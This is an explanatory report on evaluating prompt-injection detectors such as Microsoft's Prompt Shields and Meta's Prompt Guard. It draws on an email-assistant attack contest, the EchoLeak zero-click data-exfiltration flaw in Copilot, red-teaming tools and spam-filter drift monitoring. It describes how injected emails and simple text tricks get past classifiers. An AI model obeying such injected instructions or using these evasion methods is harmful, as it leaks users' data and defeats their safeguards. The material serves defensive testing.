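Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer to report a team success rate, which is the number of teams that solved a challenge divided by the number that attempted it. A rate per submission would depend on which challenges teams chose to practise on, since many developed an attack on one challenge and then reused it on others.

The table's team success rate is for the most complex scenario with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The average number of attempts covers all four scenarios in the first phase and excludes teams that never succeeded. The last two columns come from a later experiment, in which the researchers ran the detectors on every email that had made the assistant use its email tool.

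| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success | Detection rate, first-phase attacks | Detection rate, second-phase attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield, first version | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker, on the Phi-3 model | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Language-model judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| All four together | 16.6% | – | – | – |

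Microsoft's production classifier, Prompt Shield, did worst on every measure. The order of the defences is more certain than the gaps between them, because the groups may have been small. Rates such as 52.9% and 31.8% would fit groups of only 17 and 22 teams. The number of attempts against Prompt Shield averaged 89 with a standard deviation of 426, so a few persistent teams account for much of that average.

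The judge's 99.4% may overstate how well it works. Teams made hundreds of failed attempts against the judge, and each one that would have worked on the assistant without the judge went into the pool of attacks for the later experiment. A detector that blocks many attacks therefore adds many to the pool that it will catch again. But teams also had to make nearly six times as many attempts against the judge as against Prompt Shield, and that comparison doesn't depend on the pool. The judge's main drawback is the cost of another language model run for every incoming email.

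Microsoft's updated classifier was only slightly better than the old one. It detected 67.8% of the first-phase attacks, up from 60.4%, and 48.7% of the second-phase attacks, up from 42.5%. Because the updated classifier did worse on the second-phase attacks than the old one had done on the first-phase attacks, a vendor running a live service could improve its detector and still see its detection rate fall as attacks change.

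For the later experiment, the researchers set the threshold for Prompt Shield and TaskTracker at 0.99, and neither flagged any of the harmless synthetic emails. Customers of Prompt Shields couldn't repeat this because the service doesn't give them a score. If the harmless set was the 300 emails mentioned earlier, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. Real business email also contains many legitimate requests to send or confirm something, and Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that text classifiers can't distinguish these from attacks written in the same style.

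The attackers look much weaker when success is counted by submission, since fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions completed every step. The organisers let the assistant process flagged emails too, to see what each would have done. About 21,400 flagged emails would have achieved the full goal, and about 3,000 unflagged emails did achieve it, so the defences stopped about seven of every eight emails that would otherwise have worked.

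The assistant used its email tool for about 19% of the flagged emails but only 4% of the others. Abdelnabi and colleagues take this as evidence of the trade-off between evading a detector and getting the model to follow the injected instructions. Part of the gap may arise simply because the unflagged group includes every email from the spotlighting challenges, which had no detector. In most of the spotlighting challenges that used Phi-3, the other assistant model, almost no attack succeeded, which lowers the rate for unflagged emails.

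Combining defences worked best. In the later experiment, the judge, TaskTracker and Prompt Shield together detected 99.8% of first-phase attacks, although the judge and TaskTracker detected nearly as many without Prompt Shield. In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant, but the organisers had changed so many things at once that they can't tell which change was responsible.

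### What Microsoft released, and what the contest can settle

The organisers published the contest software, every submission, and the settings and outputs of all the defences. They also released the defences, except for Microsoft's classifier, for which they supplied the label it gave each submission. Other researchers can therefore recalculate every rate in the table but can't run new attacks on the version of the classifier that contestants faced. They can use the current Prompt Shields service, but Microsoft may have changed it since the contest.

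The published attacks still work as a static test for newer models. They succeeded against GPT-5 in 22.8% of cases, although attacks in earlier benchmarks for agents had succeeded against it at most 0.2% of the time. They also succeeded in 32% of cases against Meta SecAlign, the model that Nasr and colleagues defeated with their adaptive search.

Microsoft's staff deserve some credit for publishing a result that reflects badly on a product their employer sells. But they were not neutral about the alternatives, since Spotlighting and TaskTracker both come from Microsoft's researchers, and five of the six core organisers had written the TaskTracker paper. The organisers say they chose the production classifier because the open classifiers available at the time raised more false alarms.

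The contest tested a simulated assistant, not Copilot. The simulated assistant could send messages without its user's approval, which Copilot requires. The attackers in the contest also had one narrow goal. Their high success rate shows that the classifier is a weak barrier by itself, which is consistent with Microsoft's advice to use several layers of defense.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, while the contest's first phase was still running, a security start-up called Aim Security told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Copilot itself. Aim had spent about three months working out how the product worked. The flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, let an attacker extract a company's internal data by sending an email that got past Copilot's injection filter. The recipient didn't have to click on anything.

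Microsoft first tried to repair the flaw in April, according to Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, interviewed in Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). Microsoft found further problems in May and finished the repair that month, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports. Aim waited for the repair before publishing on 11 June. The flaw was listed the same day in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. The entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

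Gruss said the whole process took five months, which he called very long for a flaw of this kind. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had affected no customers. It also stated in its security notice that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. No harm has come to light, but outsiders cannot verify this because only Microsoft could check all its customers' records.

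Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so every customer received it, including those that would have put off installing an update. This is the main benefit of making the vendor responsible for the safety system. The drawback is that customers couldn't have made the repair themselves if they had wanted it sooner, and for most of those five months they didn't know it was needed. Publishing earlier would have let customers take precautions, but it would also have helped attackers find the flaw.

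Customers could have limited the damage in advance. Ensar Seker of the security company SOCRadar, quoted by SC Media, advised organisations to stop assistants such as Copilot from reading external email, to label sensitive data so that software can flag requests for it, and to filter suspicious links. Customers could also have reduced the number of files that each employee, and therefore Copilot, could open. These precautions would have helped even customers who had never heard of EchoLeak, but stopping Copilot from reading external email makes it less useful to people who deal with outsiders all day.

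Microsoft has since given customers a setting for the first of these precautions. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a rule, still in preview in July 2026, that keeps Copilot from using messages from outside senders. The rule is off by default, according to itelio's *Microsoft Purview*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to customers. Microsoft now leaves customers to decide how to balance safety against usefulness here, a decision it largely made itself in 2025.

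Microsoft has continued to find or receive reports of Copilot flaws that could disclose information. It published one in June 2026 as *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Its advisory on another, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, again says customers don't need to do anything.

### What Microsoft tells customers to test

Microsoft gives its fullest advice to customers that build their own applications. *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells them to assume that some injections will succeed, to evaluate the risk during design, and to keep monitoring the product in use. It adds that no combination of defences suits every system, so customers must evaluate each system separately. It also warns that detectors will sometimes block legitimate actions.

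Microsoft offers PyRIT, a free toolkit that customers can use to automate attacks on their own AI systems and find weaknesses. Its documentation for the detector, Prompt Shields, mostly explains how to find mistakes in the settings. If Prompt Shields misses an expected attack, the customer should check that it is assigned to the right application and scans at the point where the attack arrives. If there are too many false alarms, the customer can switch from blocking to annotating, check which types of attack the detector reported, and consider exempting trusted sources. Exemptions are risky because the detector won't scan any text that an attacker manages to place in an exempted source.

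Customers can also use the annotation setting to measure the detector on their own documents. Suppose a customer sends 2,000 ordinary documents and 200 containing injections through its application in a test environment, and the service flags 30 of the ordinary documents and 140 of those with injections. The false-positive rate is 1.5% and the detection rate is 70%. The customer then has to turn on blocking, or write code that responds to the labels, and attack the complete application. It also has to repeat the measurement regularly.

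If the detection rate is too low, the customer can't retrain Prompt Shields but can add another detector or restrict what the application may do.

Copilot customers have less to test. Microsoft advises them to review Copilot's answers, limit the data it can reach and report any flaws they find. They can also check that the protections they have paid for cover everyone. In July 2026, Microsoft began a preview of another detector, which scans incoming email for injections and quarantines suspect messages before Copilot can read them. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that the detector is on by default, but only for customers with the more expensive of the two Defender plans, and that general release was due in early September.

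Shared mailboxes, such as one for customer enquiries, are a likely gap in the new protection. They receive email from strangers, and Copilot can read them for any employee with access, but a company may not have bought Defender licences for them. Office 365 for IT Pros provides a script that administrators can use to search 90 days of message records for shared mailboxes that receive outside email. Administrators still have to rely on Microsoft to know how many injections the detector catches in protected mailboxes.

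## A classifier the customer runs: Meta's Prompt Guard

Prompt Guard (many researchers write PromptGuard) is a detector that anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download and run. Customers see the score for every input, whereas Microsoft's Prompt Shields gives them only a true or false answer. They can also choose the threshold, retrain the model on their own text, and test it without a query limit. Microsoft can change Prompt Shields at any time, but a customer's copy of Prompt Guard stays the same until the customer retrains or replaces it. Customers therefore don't have to wonder, as Perspective's users did, whether the vendor has retrained the model since the last test.

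An attacker with a copy of the model can do all of this too. Meta warns in its documentation for the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, that attackers may use the open model to build texts that mislead it. They can practise on their own copy, so a limit on queries to the customer's application only restricts their final attempts. A customer that retrains the model has a version outsiders lack, but attacks that beat the public version may still work on the retrained one.

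Repairs don't reach customers automatically either. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak on its own servers, but Meta can only publish a new version and tell developers to migrate, as it does in *Llama Prompt Guard 2*. In June 2026, more than a year after the second version came out, the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed 897,744 downloads of the first version in the previous month and 147,935 of the second version's larger model. One automated system can download a model many times, so these aren't counts of customers, but the old version was clearly still in demand.

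### Two versions and Meta's figures

Meta released the first version in July 2024. It labels text as benign, jailbreak or injection. "Jailbreak" covers open attempts to override the model's instructions, and "injection" covers any out-of-place command in a document or web page. Meta suggested filtering outside documents for both, but users' messages only for jailbreaks, because users need freedom in how they phrase requests.

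Meta reported detection rates of at least 99.5% and false-positive rates below 1% on test prompts from the same datasets as the training data. The model detected 97.5% of jailbreaks in a separate English set and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts. It detected 71.4% of indirect injections from another source, with a false-positive rate of 1.0%. Meta said the near-perfect results didn't represent how the model would perform in a new application without retraining.

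In 2024 researchers reported that simple changes to the way text breaks into tokens could get attacks past the first version. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes a second version, with a modified tokeniser meant to resist such changes. Meta also enlarged the training data and added a penalty for extreme confidence on harmless training prompts, to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. The model now comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The smaller one is faster but less reliable outside English.

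| Meta's results | First version | Version 2, 86M | Version 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, English | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| AUC, several languages | 0.983 | 0.995 | 0.942 |
| Detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, English | 21.2% | 97.5% | 88.7% |
| AgentDojo attacks prevented, at a 3% loss of usefulness | 67.6% | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Time to classify 512 tokens | 92.4 ms | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms |

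The first version ranked almost 99% of attack-benign pairs correctly but caught only about a fifth of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Meta had advised customers who found a 3–5% false-positive rate too high to raise the threshold or retrain the model. These later figures suggest that raising the threshold alone could have caused the detector to miss most attacks.

The 97.5% figure for version 2 comes from a private benchmark, so outsiders can't check it. Meta says the benchmark's datasets were distinct from those used in training. Independent results at the same false-positive rate are much lower, at most 12.5% in *From Detection to Decision*. Both figures can be correct for the prompts tested, so customers have little idea how well the classifier will work on their own prompts.

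Meta also narrowed what the detector flags. Version 2 has no injection label, which Meta found "too broad to be useful". It flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not they are harmful or likely to work. A polite hidden request for an assistant to favour one company, like those Microsoft found behind summary buttons, may therefore fall outside its scope. This may partly explain why version 2 caught only 37.3% of the indirect injections in Fomin's tests.

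### Meta's instructions and the licence

Meta tells customers to retrain the detector on text from their own application, which it says improves accuracy and reduces false positives. The first version was small enough to retrain without specialised hardware. An individual developer, MinhNghia, retrained version 2 for Vietnamese, which isn't among the eight languages Meta tested. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M vi* reports a detection rate of 98.8% for the retrained model, but such a score can be inflated if the test prompts resemble the training prompts.

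Both versions accept at most 512 tokens at once, so Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning each one. This raises the number of false positives. If each harmless segment has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in a harmless document of 20 segments is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A customer whose application processes long reports therefore has to measure false positives per document.

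Under the version 2 licence, Meta supplies the model "as is", without any warranty. The customer is solely responsible for deciding whether the model is suitable and accepts the risks of using it. Meta excludes liability for lost profits and indirect damage, and the customer must indemnify Meta against other people's claims arising from the customer's use of the model.

Customers can also rent Prompt Guard from a company that hosts it. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* repeats Meta's figures of 97.5% and 81.2%. Groq runs the model with reduced numerical precision in places where it says this doesn't affect accuracy. Customers should test the hosted copy before relying on Meta's figures.

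### Planning a test

Suppose an insurer builds an assistant that reads emails about claims, looks up policies and sends replies. The insurer first states the harm it wants to prevent, which is an email making the assistant send one policyholder's data to somebody else. Testers can then count an attack as successful if it causes that harm, whatever label the detector gives the email. The definition has to come from the application because a request that is valid in one setting can be dangerous in another, as Eisele (2026) points out in *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*. For example, an email quoting a prompt injection is normal at a security company's help desk but odd in a claims inbox.

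The insurer then collects several months of ordinary, harmless emails from the real application, in every language its customers use, including angry messages, forwarded threads and long attachments. Examples written for the test would probably contain fewer of the odd phrases that cause false alarms. Someone also has to check the collection for real attacks. Because the insurer runs the detector itself, its policyholders' emails don't have to leave the company.

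Next it chooses classes of attack that could cause the stated harm. The classes should differ in where the text arrives (message or attachment), what it asks for, and how it is worded. Some attacks should look like normal business requests, even though Meta designed version 2 for more explicit attacks. At least one tester should also use the detector's scores to revise failed attacks, since a real attacker with a copy of the detector can do the same.

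### Setting the threshold

In *SelfGrader*, a paper on a jailbreak detector, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) aim to minimise the sum of the attack success rate and the false-positive rate, so a percentage point of each counts equally. That would be a poor rule for the insurer if it receives 4,000 harmless emails a day and one attack a month, because each extra point of false positives would hold up 40 emails a day.

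The insurer therefore first decides what false-positive rate it can tolerate. If its staff can review 20 wrongly flagged emails a day, the limit is 0.5%. The insurer then scores 2,000 harmless emails and sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest score. If no scores are tied, exactly ten emails, or 0.5%, score above it.

The insurer then measures the false-alarm rate on another 2,000 emails, because it chose the threshold to fit the first set. Suppose the detector flags 14 of the new emails, or 0.7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.2%, so staff might face 15 to 47 false alarms a day. The insurer can accept that, collect more emails to narrow the range, or raise the threshold and measure again on a third set. With the threshold fixed, it measures the detection rate on attacks it didn't use for retraining.

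### How many attacks are enough

If the detector misses a share *p* of attacks, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 attacks, *p* is 0.0099, so a detector that caught all 300 could still miss about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives nearly the same answer.

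| Independent attacks tested, none missed | Highest miss rate still compatible, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same calculation applies to false positives. A tester needs to run a detector on about 3,000 harmless emails with no false alarms to show that it flags fewer than 0.1% of such emails.

Published tests are often much smaller. *Prompt Injection Guardrail*, an individual developer's page for another downloadable detector, reports perfect results on 53 handwritten prompts. The developer sensibly advises readers to trust a different test, in which the detector caught 58 of 60 attacks, because only that test set had no influence on training or on the choice of model. With only 60 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate still runs from about 0.4% to 11.5%.

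These calculations hold only for attacks like the ones sampled, and a real attacker doesn't pick texts at random from the insurer's collection. The attacks must also be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one trick might all fail for the same reason, and the tester would then learn little more than from a single attempt.

### Testing the whole application

A good result for the detector doesn't show that the assistant is safe or still useful. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) placed Prompt Guard inside simulated AgentDojo agents built on two small language models. The table averages results across five types of fixed attack, each tried on 420 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The last row covers 97 tasks with no attack.

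| | Qwen3-4B, no detector | Qwen3-4B, Prompt Guard | Llama-3.1-8B, no detector | Llama-3.1-8B, Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 33.3% | 10.3% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| User's tasks completed under attack | 44.5% | 25.5% | 33.1% | 18.1% |
| User's tasks completed with no attack | 61.9% | 63.9% | 40.2% | 32.0% |

Prompt Guard stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the agents also completed far fewer of their users' tasks while under attack. He and colleagues explain that the detector discards the whole flagged document, including the information the user needed. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the insurer's work could succeed by getting the detector to discard genuine emails. Deleting only the suspicious passage might preserve more of the work, but it depends on finding the whole injection.

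The average combines very different results for different types of attack. With Qwen3-4B, Prompt Guard reduced the success rate of attacks that openly tell the agent to ignore its instructions from 25.2% to zero. For attacks that draw on knowledge of the agent's tools, the rate fell only from 41.9% to 31.2%, so a customer that tested only the first type would have greatly overestimated Prompt Guard's protection.

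The results also varied with the language model. Without attacks, the Qwen agent completed about as many of the 97 tasks with the detector as without it, but the Llama agent completed eight fewer with the detector added. A customer should repeat the test whenever it changes the language model, the model's instructions, or the tools the model can use. If it replaces or retrains the detector, it should also set a new threshold. Between tests, it can monitor live inputs for changes.

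### What testing tools automate

Free tools can automate much of the repetitive testing. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) describes garak as an open-source scanner from NVIDIA for weaknesses in language models. Garak sends prompts from a library of known attacks and checks the replies. Microsoft's PyRIT can also rewrite attacks and continue them over several turns of a conversation. With promptfoo, developers list test cases in a file and rerun them after each change to the application.

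With any of these tools, the insurer still has to decide which harm matters to it and how many delayed emails it can tolerate. Testers have to supply harmless text and check whether an attack that appears to succeed really caused the harm. They may also need to adapt the attacks to the defence, since those in a ready-made library are fixed.

Red Hat, a software company, publishes instructions for customers to test their own detectors. It helps develop NeMo Guardrails, a free framework for adding safety checks to applications. Red Hat Developer's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) shows how to try these checks on an ordinary computer, without a language model or cloud service. Geada's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) continues with tests on large public datasets. Such datasets are convenient for a first check, but Meta trained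 Prompt Guard partly on public datasets, so its training data may already include some of the test prompts.

In October 2026 Red Hat published *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), which compares Jev's decision models with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and speed. A decision model reads a text and a question about it, then returns a probability for each possible answer without writing a reply. Customers need all three measures, because an accurate but slow detector may be impractical to run on every message. But Red Hat develops and supports one side of the comparison, and the choice of prompts, thresholds and hardware can favour either side. Customers would do better to rerun the comparison on their own text than to adopt its ranking.

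### Counting distinct failures

Automated tools can produce thousands of successful attacks, and a large total can make testing look more thorough than it is. In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks became easier to hijack in three of four tests. The finding comes from He and colleagues, who ran two attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks.

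PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks against Qwen3-4B and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attack methods that neither had been trained on. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of 40 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks in 11.

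That gap of eight tasks is the strongest evidence. In the other three comparisons, which used a different model or retraining method, the copies were only one or two tasks apart, once in PISmith's favour. The 40 tasks were also unusually vulnerable, because the researchers had chosen ones that simple attacks already defeated. The experiment shows that collecting more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but not that it usually produces a worse one. PIPETTE-Red, the attack program built by He and colleagues, collected the most attacks and produced the most resistant models.

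He and colleagues suspect that the older programs keep reusing a trick once it works. Both encourage variety in wording, but RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy this requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To look for repetition in the underlying tricks, the researchers sorted attacks by strategy:

1. A language model reads each successful attack, names the strategies in it, marks the relevant words, and explains how they redirect the agent. The explanation leaves out details such as names and account numbers.
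2. A second program converts the explanations into lists of numbers and finds a small set of strategies that can be combined to reproduce them. One attack may use several strategies at once.
3. The researchers merge strategies whose descriptions are nearly identical.
4. For each new attack, a language model grades from 1 to 5 how well the known strategies explain it. They rescale the grade so that 1 means fully explained and 0 means new.

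The researchers who built PIPETTE-Red then checked how well each program's collection of attacks explained attacks from an unfamiliar method. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE-Red's later reached about 0.60. This supports the suspicion of repetition, but the measure is the researchers' own and depends on a language model's judgement. They had also rewarded PIPETTE-Red for finding attacks that scored low against its own earlier collection.

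A customer with fewer attacks can sort them by hand. The insurer might count two successful attacks as one failure of the detector if they work for the same reason and the same repair stops both. If 500 successful emails use only 12 strategies, and 430 of the emails use the same one, the insurer should report the 12 strategies as well as the 500 emails. When it retrains the detector, it should leave some strategies out of the training data and test on those, to find out whether the repair also stops strategies the detector wasn't trained on.

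### Who tests and who buys testing

Abnormal, an email-security company that classifies billions of emails a week, has the staff and data to do this work itself. Its *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* compares 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails, each modelled on a difficult case from live use. The company's engineers ran 34 open models on their own systems and retrained one of the small ones.

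Abnormal cared most about how many attacks a model caught when 99% of its flags were correct, because each false alarm removes a legitimate email from someone's inbox. Most of the models, including every open model the company ran itself, caught only a small fraction of attacks at that level. OpenAI's Decisions API caught far more. These results are a reason for caution about downloadable models in general, although attacks are probably much rarer in real inboxes than in this test set, which would lower the share of correct flags.

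Few companies have Abnormal's supply of examples. A small firm may be able to run Prompt Guard on its existing computers but have nobody who can write varied attacks or judge the results.

Some large companies buy both the detector and the testing. Help Net Security's *F5 targets AI runtime risk with new guardrails and adversarial testing tools* (2026) reports that F5, which sells network and security products, offers guardrails together with automated red teaming. F5 claims to have customers in the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, including financial and healthcare firms, and to add more than 10,000 attack techniques to its database every month. A buyer should ask how many of those are distinct strategies. Using one supplier for both makes it easier to fix the weaknesses that testing finds, but it also means F5 is testing a defence it sells.

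Other customers hire people to do the testing. CyberSecTools' *AI Security Gateway™ vs HackerOne AI Red Teaming*, a page in a product directory, describes a HackerOne service in which human researchers attack a customer's AI system for a limited period, using a test plan tailored to that system. The directory recommends the service for periodic checks of high-risk systems, not for daily monitoring. These descriptions show that such services are on sale, but not how many customers use them or how well they work. Even a customer that hires testers has to provide harmless text from its own application and decide how many false alarms it can accept.

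## Monitoring after release: email spam and phishing filters

Periodic checks by hired testers cover only the attacks those testers think of. Email filters face real attackers every day, so their operators also measure how the filters perform on live messages and use the results to decide when to change them. Research from 2004 and 2005 explains why a filter gets worse without this monitoring.

### Early research on spammers who adapt

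Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and a spammer. Their filter gives each feature of a message, such as a word, a positive or negative weight, and flags the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. The spammer can lower the sum by changing the message, but each change has a cost because it may make the message worse at selling. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes for which

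total reduction in score ≥ score − threshold,

and makes them only if they cost less than getting past the filter is worth.

For example, a message might score 3 points above the filter's spam threshold. One change lowers the score by 2 and costs the spammer $1, another lowers it by 1.5 and costs $2, and a third lowers it by 4 and costs $6. The cheapest way past the filter is to make the first two changes, which together lower the score by 3.5 and cost $3. A spammer who would earn $5 from delivery will make them, but one who would earn $2 won't. A filter that can be fooled can therefore still work if fooling it costs more than the spammer would gain.

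Dalvi and colleagues distinguished spammers' adaptation from ordinary drift, such as holiday greetings becoming more common in December, which happens whatever the filter does. Spammers change their messages because of the filter, so each repair leads them to change again. Dalvi and colleagues built a classifier that anticipates the spammer's best response, and in their experiments it greatly outperformed an ordinary one. But they assumed that the spammer knew everything about the original filter.

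Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic. Their attacker can only submit messages and see whether the filter flags them. The attacker wants a message close to the minimal adversarial cost,

MAC = min a(x), over all messages x that the filter passes,

where a(x) is what the attacker loses by sending *x* instead of the ideal sales pitch. For filters that add up weights for the words present, and when every change costs the same, Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can find a message costing at most twice the minimum. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of words, and the attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the whole filter.

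Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, reports that criminals now sell a kit that tests scam emails against spam filters and uses language models to rewrite the blocked ones.

Researchers evaded Proofpoint's filter with the help of a substitute model. The filter had left its scores in email headers, and outsiders could use them to build a copy of the model, according to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It said that the exposed score was an intermediate one and that the company updates its spam rules every five minutes. Frequent updates should make a copied model go out of date, but the response includes no test of how quickly.

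### What the operator records

The operator logs the score, threshold, model version and filter action for every message. Without the version, the operator can't tell whether a rise in flags came from new attacks or a new model. Reviewers then label random samples of flagged and passed messages. The flagged sample shows what share of flags are correct.

Recipients provide more labels when they report spam in their inbox or rescue a legitimate message from the junk folder. These reports are easy to collect, but they don't represent all mistakes. People report newsletters they are tired of and overlook convincing scams. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a study in one large organisation, 684 people received simulated phishing emails written by a language model; 87 people clicked the link and 35 entered data. People who are fooled have no reason to report the message at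 the time. Spammers can also open accounts and mark their own mail as legitimate, so the operator should check reports before training on them.

### Estimating missed attacks

People often complain when a filter wrongly blocks a message, but a missed attack triggers no alarm, and the filter logs it as harmless. The number of attacks caught therefore doesn't show how many were missed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Drives Doubling of Phishing Attacks in a Year* (2026), the security vendor Cofense found that filters caught a phishing email every 19 seconds in 2025, compared with every 42 seconds in 2024. More attacks, better detection or wider coverage could each explain the increase.

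The operator can estimate misses by auditing a random sample of passed messages. In this hypothetical example, a filter handles 1,000,000 messages a day.

| | Messages | Audited | Attacks found | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 500 | 450 | 18,000 |
| Passed | 980,000 | 2,000 | 6 | 2,940 |

Reviewers found attacks in 0.3% of the passed sample, which suggests that the filter misses 2,940 attacks a day and detects 18,000 out of 20,940, or 86%. That estimate rests on only six attacks, so its margin of error is wide. The 95% confidence interval for the share of passed messages that are attacks runs from about 0.11% to 0.65%, which means the filter may miss between 1,100 and 6,400 attacks a day and its detection rate could be between 74% and 94%. Halving the width of the interval for the share of attacks takes roughly four times as many reviews.

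Because attacks are rare among passed messages, occasional reviewer errors matter too. If reviewers mistake one harmless message in a thousand for an attack, about two of the six messages labeled as attacks are harmless. A second reviewer can easily recheck those six, but would need far longer to look for missed attacks among the other 1,994.

Operators can make better use of reviewers' time by sampling borderline messages at a higher rate. Suppose 30,000 of the passed messages scored just below the threshold and 950,000 scored well below it, and reviewers audit 1,000 from each group. They find 60 attacks in the borderline group and one in the low-scoring group, which gives estimates of 1,800 and 950 missed attacks, or 2,750 in total. The estimate of 950 is based on a single message, so the true number could be anywhere from about 24 to 5,300. Even so, an operator who audited only borderline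 messages would learn nothing about the attacks that the filter confidently labelled harmless.

A second filter can find some of the first one's misses. StrongestLayer (2026), a security vendor, analysed 2,042 attacks that its own product caught after Microsoft's filter or other leading ones had let them through. The company reports that 100% of these attacks got past the existing filters, but it included only attacks that had done so. The sample can't be used to calculate a detection rate because it omits the attacks that the first filters stopped and those that both filters missed.

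### Detecting drift

Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, divide drift into changes in P(x), the mix of inputs, and changes in P(y|x), the probability that an input with given features belongs to a given class. An operator can notice a change in P(x) without labels. For example, the share of messages scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 may rise from 1% to 3% in a week, because of an attack or some harmless cause such as the start of tax season. A change in P(y|x) can leave every score unchanged. If criminals start copying a document-signing service's notices word for word, messages that used to be harmless become suspect, and the operator can detect this only with fresh labels.

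Fernando and Komninos measured the effect of drift using classifiers trained on web addresses, not email text. Their best model, trained on addresses from 2016, detected 86.3% of phishing addresses from that year but only 56.2% of those from 2019, 65.9% from 2021 and 56.9% from 2024. Its false-positive rate rose from 10.8% to between 19.3% and 33.4%. The addresses came from several collections, so part of the drop may be due to differences between sources, as in Fomin's benchmark. The partial recovery in 2021 also suggests time wasn't the only cause.

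Their remedy measures how far each new address lies from typical phishing and harmless examples. It reverses the classifier's label if the address lies closer to the other class, and flags the classifier for retraining once too many addresses look abnormal. On the 2019 data, this raised detection to 74.3% and reduced false positives from 21.4% to 9.1%.

Drift can also happen overnight. Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters to stop filters from recognising words. It discovered the campaign while researching protection against prompt injection, where the method was already familiar. The Indian Express' *What is ASCII smuggling* (2026) reports that detections jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million on one day in February 2026. They reached 2.5 million within four days and fell sharply in mid-May. A monthly audit could have detected this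 campaign weeks after it started. The counts cover only messages in which Microsoft's software recognised the method, so they don't show how many similar messages it missed.

### Retraining, comparison and staged release

An operator can retrain a filter on a fixed schedule or wait for signs of drift. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a group of classifiers that detects when its performance may be declining and retrains itself. On spam blogs, it needed far fewer retrainings than a fixed schedule. Labeling the new data usually takes the most work. In malware detection, according to *Trident* (2026), the most common approach is to have experts label selected new samples, often those least like the training data.

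Before replacing the old model, the operator can run both on the same live messages while only the old one acts. Anthropic did this when its final classifier system scored a month of traffic without blocking anything. Reviewers need to examine only messages on which the models disagree, because the comparison doesn't depend on how many attacks both miss. Suppose the new model flags 2,000 messages that the old one passes, and passes 1,000 that the old one flags. Reviewers sample 200 from each group. If 160 of the first sample are attacks, the new model catches about 1,600 attacks that the old one missed and adds about 400 false alarms. If 50 of the second sample are attacks, it misses about 250 that the old one caught and removes about 750 false alarms. The net result is about 1,350 more attacks caught and 350 fewer false alarms.

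The operator then moves perhaps 1% of mailboxes to the new model and expands the release over several days. It decides in advance what would stop the release, such as a set rise in the share of flagged messages that recipients rescue. This stage is better at finding software faults and false alarms than missed attacks. In the earlier example, 1% of mailboxes would receive only about 30 missed attacks a day among nearly 10,000 passed messages, too few for a small audit to find reliably.

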